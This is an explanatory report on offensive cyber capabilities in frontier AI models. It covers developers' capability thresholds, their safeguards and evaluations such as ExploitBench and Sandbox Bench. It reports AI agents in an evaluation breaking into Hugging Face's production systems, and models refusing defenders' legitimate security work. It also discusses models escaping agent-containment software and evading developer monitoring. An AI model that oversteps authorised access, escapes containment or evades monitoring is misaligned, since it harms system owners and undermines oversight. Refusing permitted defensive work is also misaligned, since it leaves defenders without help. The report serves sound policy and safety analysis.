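# Dual-use cyber capabilities in frontier AI: how developers and data firms set policy and build safeguards

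## Offensive cyber capabilities in AI models and the firms that handle them

Advanced AI models can read a program's source code, find security flaws, and write code that exploits them. This is called offensive cyber capability, the ability to find, exploit or chain together weaknesses in computer systems to gain access or cause damage. It is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge or action can protect a system or harm it. Frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train the most capable general models, have to decide how much of this capability to release, to whom, and with what safeguards. Data-analytics firms such as Palantir, which build those models into systems for companies and governments, face a similar decision at the customer's site.

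### Vulnerabilities, exploits and the course of an intrusion

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that someone can use to break its security. Most are ordinary programming or design mistakes. In *Common cyber attacks* (2016), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) adds that attackers can also exploit features that work as intended but can be misused, such as macros in office documents, and user errors, such as leaving a default password unchanged. When NCSC wrote, the US national vulnerability database had gained nearly 8,000 verified flaws in twelve months.

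A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about or has not fixed, so even a careful owner has no patch to install. Zero-days sold for hundreds of thousands of pounds in 2016, according to the NCSC, but the advantage they give can be brief. Once a secret technique becomes known, others turn it into a reusable tool, sometimes within days.

An exploit is working code, or a procedure, that uses a vulnerability. Turning a flaw into an exploit takes work. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for AI models, illustrates the steps with an old flaw in PHP, a language that runs many websites. An analysis explains which function mishandles errors and what could go wrong. A proof of concept is a small input that makes PHP crash, which shows that the flaw is real and reachable. The public exploit gives an outsider control of the server.

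How hard all this is depends on the target. A hardened target is a system with strong, up-to-date defences. OpenSSF (2025), an open-source security foundation, quotes a narrow definition of hardening in its glossary, which is patching vulnerabilities and turning off unneeded services. Nobody has drawn a sharp line between hardened targets and others. Several AI developers use "hardened" or similar words when they define dangerous capability, yet Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from a nonprofit that the leading developers back, acknowledges that developers have little agreement on what good security practice is.

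The NCSC divides an intrusion into four stages. First, the attacker surveys the target, looking for software versions, open services and employees who might reveal information. In the delivery stage, the attacker gets into a position to use a flaw, perhaps with an email attachment or a false website. In the breach, the exploit runs and gives the attacker some access. In the final stage, the attacker uses that access and may take over more accounts, copy files, redirect payments or shut machines down. Security specialists call such a sequence a kill chain, and an AI model could help at any point along it.

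### One request from three people

Suppose a company runs a login server, which checks a username and password before letting anyone into the company's systems. Someone asks an AI model to test the server for flaws and show which ones can be exploited.

A server's owner might ask an AI model to find the server's weaknesses in order to fix them. A hired tester might ask because the owner has signed a contract for a penetration test, a staged break-in meant to find weaknesses before a criminal does. An intruder might ask in order to get in. A competent model would do the same things in each case. It would compare the server's software with lists of published flaws, check how the server handles repeated wrong guesses and malformed input, and then trigger each suspected flaw to find out whether it is real. The owner needs that last step as much as the intruder does, because anyone with a limited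 repair budget needs to know which flaws are real.

The difference is authorisation, meaning permission from a system's owner to test or enter it within a stated scope. The owner has it by right, the tester has it in writing for certain machines and dates, and the intruder doesn't have it. British law makes the same distinction. Under section 1 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person commits an offence by making a computer do something with intent to get at programs or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it. American prosecutors also consider purpose. Under a policy the Department of Justice announced in 2022, they should not charge good-faith security research, which means access solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw. The policy covers an independent researcher with no contract and no bad intent, whose request to the model would also read exactly like the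 intruder's.

A model cannot tell from a conversation alone whether a user is authorised to test a system. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could precede either a patch or an attack. Users can say they have permission, but they may be lying. Saebo and colleagues tested the effect of such statements by adding short introductions to 50 tasks, for instance that the user was carrying out a penetration test for a client, and giving the tasks to five models. Three models hardly changed their behaviour. When the user claimed to be working on a lab assignment, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra refused 20.8% of the risky requests, down from 54.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 became more cautious in response to the same claim, and its help with safe requests fell from 53.4% to 37.0%.

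Neither believing nor ignoring a user's claim to be a security tester seems right. Anyone can type the claim, but if the model ignores it, honest testers gain nothing by telling the truth. Developers have therefore begun to rely on identity checks and account history as well as the prompt. In OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the model refuses a prompt at the ordinary level of access but writes working exploit code for the same prompt at a vetted level.

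The wording of a request still gives some information about its purpose. A system's owner can often repair a flaw from an analysis alone, but an intruder needs an exploit or something close to one. Saebo and colleagues tested how much a partial exploit helps by giving the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash proofs of concept that were already most of an attack. The model then produced working exploits for 26 of 27 flaws, compared with 15 without the proofs of concept. The team scored models on the assumption that a safe one analyses code freely and refuses to write exploits. Hired testers are a difficult case because their job includes proving that a break-in works, and OpenAI built GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model, partly for such customers. Which approach is right depends on how well anyone can verify a tester's contract.

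### How cyber differs from biological risk

Developers tend to rate cyber and biological danger under one policy, but safeguards designed for one may not suit the other. Very few people have a legitimate need for detailed help with a dangerous pathogen, so a developer can refuse almost everyone who asks and do limited harm. Broad refusals would do more harm in cyber, where defenders use offensive techniques every working day. The NCSC noted long before the current models that attackers use tools built for penetration testers, and nobody concluded that testers should stop using them.

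AI models can hinder defenders by refusing to help with cybersecurity. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Saebo and colleagues, leading models refused to help Hugging Face with its defence, and the company switched to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

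Cyberattacks are also common, and most do limited damage. In the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, 65% of medium-sized businesses and 69% of large ones reported a breach or attack in the previous twelve months. Phishing, in which a fraudulent message tricks someone into giving something away, was by far the most common kind. The previous edition, *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025), put the average cost of a business's most disruptive breach at £1,600, based on the firms' own estimates, which may be low. IBM's average was far higher, at about $6 million across 602 breached organisations, according to ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*. The two figures are compatible because IBM looked only at organisations that had lost thousands of records, while the British average includes firms whose worst breach cost them nothing.

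The average is a poor guide to the worst case. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that people do not usually class cyber risk as catastrophic, but that the harm depends on the target. It also cites a dissenting argument that cyberwarfare should be classed as catastrophic. Frontier Model Forum suggests that AI developers can start from precedents when imagining the worst case, such as NotPetya, the malware that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world in 2017.

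A software maker that learns of a flaw can write one patch and send it to every customer, while a vaccine against a new pathogen takes months at best. AI speeds up software repair too. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which one AI system found 77% of the flaws planted in 54 million lines of code and patched 61%. It also warns that the time available to fix a flaw after its disclosure has shrunk to days in some cases. Because an attacker needs only one working flaw, faster discovery helps defenders only if they write and install patches for all of them. OpenAI and Anthropic both see patching as the slow part now, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says new GPT-5.5-Cyber outperforms Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity benchmark*.

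Other differences make cyber the harder problem. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that a would-be bioweapon maker needs a laboratory and materials that governments can regulate, whereas a cyberattack needs a laptop. Without a later physical bottleneck, preventing misuse depends more on the model and on whoever controls access to it. International law also treats the two differently. The Biological Weapons Convention bans its member states from developing or holding biological weapons, while Britain openly maintains a National Cyber Force to carry out offensive operations. A developer may therefore have lawful customers for the capabilities it is trying to restrict.

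It is unclear whether AI will favour attackers or defenders overall in cyber (the offence-defence balance). In biosecurity, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that offence already has the advantage. The uncertainty in cyber is a reason for caution about blanket refusals of cyber requests. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that refusals can block harmless defensive work and still miss malicious requests when the user disguises the intent.

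### Who controls what

The request about the login server passes through several organisations' hands, and each can stop or shape a different part of it.

A frontier developer decides what its model learns, which requests the model refuses, and which customers get the strongest version. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three kinds of safeguard, and the developer is responsible for the kind that changes the model itself. This control gives a handful of companies an unusual position in the security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes a new centre of power, in which AI companies help decide which defenders may use the most advanced tools.

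Cloud providers, such as Amazon and Microsoft, control the hosting. They run the computers on which a model operates, often resell other companies' models, and can close a customer's account. They see the account and the traffic, but they may know little about why the customer wants the login server tested. (Amazon and Microsoft train models too, and each has published its own definition of dangerous cyber capability.)

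A data-analytics firm controls the system built around the model. It decides which data the model can reach, which employees may use it, which actions need a person's approval, and what is logged. Palantir manages risk largely at this level. Such a firm is well placed to know whether the login server belongs to its customer, while the model's developer usually cannot tell. The firm can also add monitors and filters around the model, which are the Forum's second kind of safeguard, but it cannot retrain a model licensed from another company.

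Government customers control what the capabilities are used for. A defence ministry or intelligence service chooses the targets and supplies the legal authority, and some targets will be systems whose owners have not consented. Governments can also put in place the Forum's remaining kind of safeguard, society-wide measures such as regulation and shared warnings about new attacks.

Outside evaluators have narrower power. They test models and report their findings, but their influence depends on whether developers give them access and whether anyone acts on the results. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, is the most prominent outside evaluator of cyber capabilities.

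Much of this arrangement no longer applies once a developer releases an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can run it on private machines. The three open-weight models that Saebo and colleagues tested almost never refused and completed 59% to 64% of the risky tasks whose results the team could check.

### The growth of the capability

Capture-the-flag exercises give the simplest measure of progress. In these contests, which human security specialists also enter, the player has to break into a deliberately flawed system in a closed environment and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. Fouad Matin of OpenAI attributed the increase to models' ability to work for long periods. He added that defenders would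 notice such brute-force attacks "pretty easily", according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*. The exercises don't test whether a player can avoid being noticed, since the player knows there is a flag to find and usually nobody is trying to stop the attack.

By spring 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed a harder test at the UK AI Security Institute, a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon completed it in 2 of 10. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) notes that no earlier model had finished it. In 2026 testimony, the Frontier Model Forum argued that none of this should have surprised anyone who had followed the trend. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) records that in September the company gave its first Critical rating for cybersecurity, the highest on its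 scale, to GPT-6 Astra.

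## Setting the capability level at which stronger safeguards begin

Most large developers have published a safety framework, a policy that sets the safeguards a model must have at each level of dangerous capability. To set a level for hacking, a developer names a harm it wants to prevent, then works out what a model would have to be able to do to make that harm much more likely. This level of ability is the capability threshold. The framework also names the people who decide whether a model has crossed it.

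OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two cyber thresholds, both of which OpenAI has applied to real models. The framework covers only severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if it could plausibly lead to harm on that scale and tests can measure it. The harm must also be one that nobody could have caused as easily with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to repair. Cybersecurity meets these conditions, as do biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement.

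OpenAI runs automated tests on each major model before release and sends the results to its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The group decides, based on more than a single score, whether the model has crossed a threshold or whether it needs more evidence. If the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a second report on how the harm could occur, how well each safeguard works against it, and how much risk remains. The group then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which has the final say and also has a commercial interest in selling the product. A committee of the board oversees the decision.

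### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

A model reaches the High level in cyber if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by carrying out whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets without human help, or by finding and exploiting "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities automatically.

A model can also be Critical in either of two ways. It can use tools to produce "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help. Or it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" from only a general goal.

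Roughly, a High model makes familiar kinds of attack cheaper and more common, while a Critical model enables a kind with no real precedent. Several phrases in the definitions, including "reasonably hardened" and "operationally relevant", require judgement to apply.

When a model reaches High, OpenAI must protect it with stronger security controls during development and must have safeguards against misuse before releasing it to outsiders. For cyber, OpenAI also needs safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model acting against its developer's intentions, before using the model widely inside the company. The High level for biology does not have this last requirement. OpenAI adds it for cyber because a model that is good at hacking and can work alone for long periods might get past the company's monitoring, and OpenAI could then lose track of every other risk as well.

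A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. In 2025 OpenAI had not worked out what those safeguards should be, so its framework instead required a halt to further development until the company had specified them.

### The first High rating

OpenAI first applied the High level in cyber on 5 February 2026, to a programming model called GPT-5.3-Codex. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which reports the model's tests and safeguards, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence of High capability but treated the model as High as a precaution because it could not rule it out. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, went further than this evidence, calling it the company's first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026).

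OpenAI reviewed past cyber incidents that did severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid notice. It tested exploit-finding with professional-level capture-the-flag exercises, automation with its own Cyber Range (a set of simulated networks), and consistency with CVE-Bench, in which a model tries to break into web applications with real flaws. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests.

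The scores had hardly changed on two of the tests. The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, scored 87% on CVE-Bench, which fell short on consistency, and the new one scored 90%. Their capture-the-flag results were level. The pass marks work as an early warning, since OpenAI regards passing all three tests as necessary but not sufficient for High capability. Its reasons include that nobody defends the simulated networks and that flaws in web applications are less useful to an attacker than flaws in an operating system.

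An outside test suggests that the High rating for GPT-5.3-Codex did come early. Irregular, a firm that tests AI models on offensive security tasks, reports in *Model Evaluation* that the model did well on narrow, well-defined problems but completed none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, a harder test. It was weak at long-range planning and at avoiding detection. Irregular called the High rating conservative.

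Wrongly rating a model as dangerous is better than missing a dangerous one and selling it without protection, but it can inconvenience honest users. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the rating led OpenAI to train the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and to add automated monitors that sent suspicious traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. Defenders therefore got the weaker model whenever their work looked suspicious.

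### Anthropic's policy and its missing cyber threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in force from 8 July 2026, has no cyber threshold. It lists four other thresholds. One covers AI systems that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and another covers systems that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones. A third covers systems with enough access and independence to commit serious sabotage. The fourth covers systems that could automate the work of top research teams, above all in AI.

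Anthropic's older policy covered cyber. A Frontier Model Forum comparison of its members' frameworks as of January 2026 lists a cyber entry for Anthropic, defined as the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Anthropic probably removed the entry in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February and which Anthropic (2026) describes in its change log as a comprehensive rewrite. The log's notes on the next three versions cover biological weapons, AI research and outside review, and don't mention cyber.

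Anthropic's introduction to the policy explains the rewrite at length but doesn't discuss cyber. The company argues that the total risk depends on what every developer does. If one paused to build safeguards and the others didn't, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its influence and its chance to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if other companies don't. This reasoning explains why the commitments became looser, but not why cyber was dropped.

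A more likely reason is how Anthropic defines "catastrophic risk". The term covers the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic wants the policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, and it addresses other concerns in its usage policy. An attack that cost a country billions of dollars might well not qualify as catastrophic, whereas OpenAI's definition of severe harm has a lower threshold.

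Anthropic's policy could still cover cyber risks indirectly. Anthropic recommends that once a model can automate AI research, its developer show that the model does not make any group of users, even one backed by a leading state, much more likely to cause catastrophic harm of any kind. But a model could become extremely good at hacking long before it could replace Anthropic's research staff, and the policy states no level of hacking ability that would by itself call for stronger protection. Leaving cyber out is defensible if people can recover from even the worst cyberattack.

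### Thresholds at other developers

Four other large developers did have cyber thresholds in January 2026. The table paraphrases these thresholds from the Frontier Model Forum's comparison, which does not include xAI, the developer of Grok.

| Developer | Cyber threshold | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | The model gives a moderately skilled person material help, beyond what public research and tools offer, to discover new high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation | Help to an attacker |
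| Google DeepMind | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Help to an attacker, and damage |
| Meta | Any of three outcomes: automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network; automated discovery and exploitation of critical zero-days in popular, secure software before defenders can patch them; widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams | The model's own ability in two cases, damage in the other |
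| Microsoft | High: meaningful help to someone of low to medium skill with highly disruptive or destructive attacks. Critical: meaningful help to a low-skilled person in finding and exploiting major vulnerabilities, or enabling a well-funded expert to attack hardened targets in new ways | Help to an attacker |

Developers repeatedly raise concerns about models that let a novice carry out a sophisticated attack and models that can run a whole attack by themselves. Nearly all of them also treat the discovery of zero-days as a major step. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the frameworks generally contain little about highly skilled, well-funded groups, which may be able to do the most harm. Microsoft's Critical level is a partial exception.

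### Ability, uplift and damage

A developer can define a threshold by what the model can do, by how much it adds to what an attacker could already do (usually called uplift), or by the damage that could result. The choice matters for models that help criminals in unspectacular ways.

A hypothetical model never finds a new vulnerability, but it writes convincing phishing messages, adapts published exploits to each victim's software, and sorts through stolen files. With its help, a gang of average skill can go from attacking five firms a month to attacking fifty.

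A threshold based on the model's own ability may well miss a gang that uses the model to carry out ten times as many attacks. The gang still chooses the victims and directs each attack, so the model isn't automating an operation from end to end, and it doesn't discover any vulnerabilities. OpenAI could still rate the model High, because the two kinds of automation in its definition are only examples, and a tenfold increase in attacks suggests that the model has removed some bottleneck. But OpenAI could never rate it Critical, however much crime it made possible. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique of the 2025 version, similarly objects that AI might greatly strengthen human attackers well before it automates their work.

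GPT-5.3-Codex may have been a mild version of this case. Irregular found that it notably helped moderately skilled operators in particular, even though it could not finish the longer scenarios. OpenAI did rate the model High, but only because it suspected the model could do more than anyone had shown.

Whether an uplift threshold would cover the gang's model depends on its wording, though uplift seems a better measure here because the model's whole effect is to help someone. Amazon's threshold requires new vulnerabilities, so the gang's model would fall below it. Microsoft's framework has a Medium level for models that partly automate tasks such as phishing for low-skilled attackers, and the gang's model would probably stay there unless the attacks became highly disruptive. A developer also needs a baseline for measuring uplift. OpenAI's biology threshold uses the tools available in 2021,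 while Amazon compares its models with whatever is public.

Most uplift thresholds are about skill, so they can miss a gang that has become faster without becoming more skilled. The Frontier Model Forum leaves open how to treat small gains for many novices compared with a large gain for one attacker. It also acknowledges that each developer must use its own judgement to interpret words such as "significant".

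A damage threshold would cover the gang's model if enough gangs used it. Meta's threshold for large-scale fraud and scams fits this case almost exactly. OpenAI's definition of severe harm would be much harder to meet. Causing $200 billion in damage would take more than 33,000 additional breaches, even at IBM's average of about $6 million per breach.

People ultimately care about damage, but a developer can't observe it before release because it depends on how many criminals adopt the model and how quickly defenders respond. For similar reasons, the Frontier Model Forum considers thresholds that set an acceptable level of risk to be the most direct kind but the hardest to apply reliably. The computing power used in training is easiest to measure, but it is a poor guide to danger, and the Forum suggests using it only to choose which models to examine.

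Most developers sensibly use capability thresholds because they can test for them, but these thresholds draw attention to impressive feats such as zero-day discovery and away from the phishing and fraud that make up much of ordinary cybercrime. To correct for this, developers could also limit how much cheaper or faster a model makes a routine attack. They could measure this without forecasting national losses by running controlled trials in which some people attempt a task with the model and others with only a search engine.

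### Safeguards without a stated standard

When a model crosses a capability threshold, OpenAI judges its safeguards by whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that this standard is almost uninformative because it would be right for any dangerous capability. The framework doesn't state how confident the company must be that the safeguards will hold. The critique finds the same weakness in the security controls, which are mostly general principles such as multi-factor authentication. It suggests that OpenAI name the attackers it expects to withstand and those it doesn't.

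Despite its objections, the critique welcomes the new attention to misaligned models inside the company, and it describes cyber misuse as fairly low-stakes while a developer can still withdraw the model, because people will probably notice small abuses before large ones.

OpenAI views its own wording differently, and in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) it presented the update as strengthening the requirements for what the phrase means in practice. The claim has some merit, because staff must decide how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and what standard it must meet, and must report the remaining risk. But OpenAI sets that standard for each release, and outsiders may never see it.

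OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it rated Critical after expert-led tests in which the model broke into well-protected software. In the company's cyber jailbreak tests, which try to get a model to give help it should refuse, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that the refusals and its other safeguards together reduced the risk enough. But its announcement gave no minimum acceptable refusal rate, so readers could not tell whether a failure rate of about one in twelve was good, barely acceptable or irrelevant to the decision.

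Anthropic defends vagueness more openly. It argues that nobody can yet specify in advance exactly which tests will show that a model is dangerous or which safeguards will be enough. Its recommendations therefore ask developers for a "strong argument" that a model is safe. The company admits that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument, and it would like independent bodies to judge all the arguments.

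Anthropic itself only sometimes requires outside review. It must obtain an outside review when a risk report covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and when the published version leaves out important information. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can also request one. Otherwise the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. If they rely heavily on the argument that competitors' models are just as risky, the board and the trust must approve as well.

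### Rewriting a framework when a model reaches it

A developer that writes its own rules can also change them as its models approach the thresholds. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later it replaced the policy that set the threshold, and turned a commitment to cut risk to an acceptable level regardless of competitors into a recommendation. The timing doesn't prove a motive, and a rewrite that long must have been under way for some time.

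OpenAI's framework had a gap at the Critical level. The company wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had already reached that level. Eleven days later, it promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to revise the framework, and Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that the revision was under way.

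The 2025 text called for a halt to development until OpenAI had specified safeguards for a Critical model, but OpenAI only partly halted development. After the Hugging Face break-in, it stopped some training for two weeks, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical, described in general terms the safeguards such a model needs, and said Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release under the existing framework. Because OpenAI published the standard and the result in the same post, outsiders could not question the standard before OpenAI applied it.

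In OpenAI's favour, the changes that summer made its practice stricter, and it accepted long delays to make them. Frameworks also need to be revisable, since nobody writing one in 2025 could have foreseen what Astra would do. OpenAI and Anthropic both try to limit revisions made for convenience. Anthropic's board must approve changes in consultation with the trust, and the company publishes a record of each change. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, but only if it admits this publicly, stays more protective than the competitor, and judges that overall risk will not rise meaningfully. The online critique endorses that clause but expresses doubt that OpenAI would keep to it.

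OpenAI does not appear to have published the revised framework by early December 2026. Its safety news page, *Safety*, lists no such document among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. In May, OpenAI published a separate framework to show how it meets new legal duties in California and the EU, but it says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

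OpenAI has described its new practice in blog posts instead. *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes safety cases, or structured arguments that a model is safe enough, and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to the public. It also says the company held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The post says the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's conclusions, whereas under the 2025 framework the group receives the test results for every covered model. The difference could be loose drafting, but people outside OpenAI can't be sure which rule applies until the company publishes the revision.

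## Testing whether a model has reached that level

A developer usually begins with automated tests, which are easy to repeat on every new version of a model. It runs them with the model's safeguards loosened or switched off, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. If the scores are high, security experts test the model on real software, and outside testers try it on tasks of their own. The developer then compares the results with the wording of the threshold.

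OpenAI followed this sequence with GPT-6 Astra. When it first warned about the model on 7 August, it had a few days of striking internal test results and some expert assessments. It had reached its conclusion only the night before. It then gathered more evidence over the three and a half weeks before the Critical rating.

### Tests that a strong model can still fail

Once every strong model scores close to the maximum on a test, the test is saturated and can't be used to tell them apart or measure further progress. Two of the tests behind OpenAI's first High rating, the capture-the-flag exercises and CVE-Bench, became saturated, and OpenAI had retired both by the time it published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Anthropic began in February 2025 with Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and has kept adding benchmarks since.

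Models have also reached the ceiling of tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Every leading model has solved AISI's basic tasks since at least February 2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Anthropic's Mythos Preview also solved, on every attempt, all six of the tasks that AISI expects to take a human expert eight hours or more. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that the institute's tasks are too short to show where the model would begin to fail.

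Saturation is easy to notice because models of clearly different strength get the same score, or one model scores as well with little effort as with a lot.

OpenAI tested Astra on four public benchmarks and two of its own, which cover different parts of an attack. SEC-bench Pro tests whether a model can find flaws in JavaScript engines, the parts of a browser that run the code in web pages. In ExploitBench and ExploitGym, the model starts with a known flaw and must produce an exploit for it. SRE-Bench tests reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without seeing its source code. Of OpenAI's own benchmarks, Sandbox Bench tests whether a model can break the kind of software the company uses to contain its AI agents, and the other is a newer version of ExploitBench.

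### Removing the safeguards

A model that refuses a hacking task gets the same score as a model that can't do it. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, for example, Astra scored 63%, but it would have scored 90% if every refusal had counted as a correct answer, so its real ability could be anywhere between the two.

Developers therefore try to measure hacking ability with the safeguards loosened or removed. OpenAI published Astra's early cyber results for the version it offers to vetted defenders, not the one ordinary customers get. Anthropic released its September model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards, for vetted users. According to the pair's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic tests Mythos to learn what the model can do and Fable to learn what the public will experience.

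The resulting scores describe what an attacker could do after getting past every safeguard. They say little about how hard that would be.

### How ExploitBench scores a model

Lee and Brumley (2026) object in *ExploitBench* that earlier tests often counted a crash as a successful attack, although taking control of the program is much harder. They collected 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, and split the work of exploiting each one into 16 steps.

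The first steps are reaching the faulty code and triggering the flaw. The model must then gain the ability to read and write memory inside V8's sandbox, a barrier meant to contain damage, and then outside it. The last two steps are taking control of the program and running code of the attacker's choosing. The model starts with the source code and the patch that fixed the flaw, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself. An automatic grader checks the advanced steps with secret values that change on every run, so a model can't pass by printing the expected answer.

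OpenAI gives a model five attempts at each flaw and counts the different steps the model completes across all five. If the attacker's code runs in any attempt, the model gets full marks for that flaw.

Suppose the test covered only three flaws. On the first, one of the model's five attempts runs the attacker's code, so the model gets 100% for that flaw even though the other four attempts failed. On the second, one attempt completes 5 steps and another completes 6, of which 3 are new, so together they complete 8 of the 16 steps and the model gets 50%. On the third, the model triggers the flaw but gets no further, completing 4 steps for 25%. Its overall score is the average, about 58%.

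Astra scored 100%, so it must have run its own code at least once for each of the 41 flaws, though the score doesn't measure how often it failed. It got the same score at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried, which suggests that the benchmark is saturated.

### Why OpenAI discounted the perfect score

OpenAI warned that the 100% might be inflated by contamination, meaning that Astra had probably learned about some old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the 2023 flaw described to it. It then recalled a different flaw, published in 2024, which the test's old version of V8 also contained, and used that one to run its code. Recalling published flaws is useful against anyone who hasn't updated their software, but it wouldn't help against a flaw nobody has published, and it isn't the skill the task was meant to measure.

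ExploitBench's grader evidently didn't reject the substitution. ExploitGym, whose 869 challenges come from ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel, uses an AI judge to confirm that the model exploited the intended flaw. Lee and Brumley avoided AI judges because they can be biased or wrong. Neither method is clearly better, since a fixed check can accept an exploit of a different flaw and an AI judge can misjudge a valid one.

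Contamination can show up in the transcript, as it did here, or as a lower score on material the model can't have seen. To check for it, OpenAI assembled 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra's result on these flaws fell to 39%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Some of that drop may come from a change of measure, since OpenAI describes the newer results by how often the model ran its own code, without ExploitBench's partial credit.

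Even so, Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far less text. It also discovered two zero-days and used them in its exploits. Nobody had reported these flaws, so Astra can't have recalled them, and finding them is better evidence of its ability than the perfect score.

Two more of OpenAI's tests are hard to pass from memory. SRE-Bench contains 262 compiled programs, built from 19 that its designers wrote privately. A model has to meet six objectives for each program. With four tries at each, Astra solved 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 68.7%. This is a large improvement, but Astra's score is so close to 100% that SRE-Bench can't show much more progress.

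Sandbox Bench has 22 targets, and all but one of the flaws were zero-days when OpenAI ran the test. Astra broke 10 of the targets and Sol broke 1. Astra did best against runtimes, the software in which other programs run, breaking 4 of 5. It also broke 5 of 14 programs for reading files and 1 of 3 programs that control traffic to the internet. OpenAI notes that further layers surround this software, so its own security doesn't rest on any of it alone.

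### The unaided browser test

A model taking a benchmark usually knows where to look, or at least that there is something to find. OpenAI's experts therefore gave Astra a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer, and asked it to break into each by finding previously unknown flaws. Astra had the source code, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 AI helpers working in parallel.

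In most AI-assisted security research, a person suggests where to look and steers the model away from dead ends. OpenAI's experts could not do either, but they watched for safety problems and checked the results.

After 29 hours, Astra had an exploit that broke out of the browser's sandbox. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official version, which took another 12 hours. When the browser opened the exploit's web page, Astra could run commands on the computer running it. The request to adapt the exploit gave Astra a little human guidance, but a real attacker would have learned that the exploit needed changes as soon as it failed.

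Astra took less than 12 hours to exploit the operating system and turn an ordinary user account into one with full control of the machine. OpenAI wrote on 1 September that Astra had combined several flaws, but according to the system card, the finished exploit used one. Either way, an attacker would first need some access to the computer.

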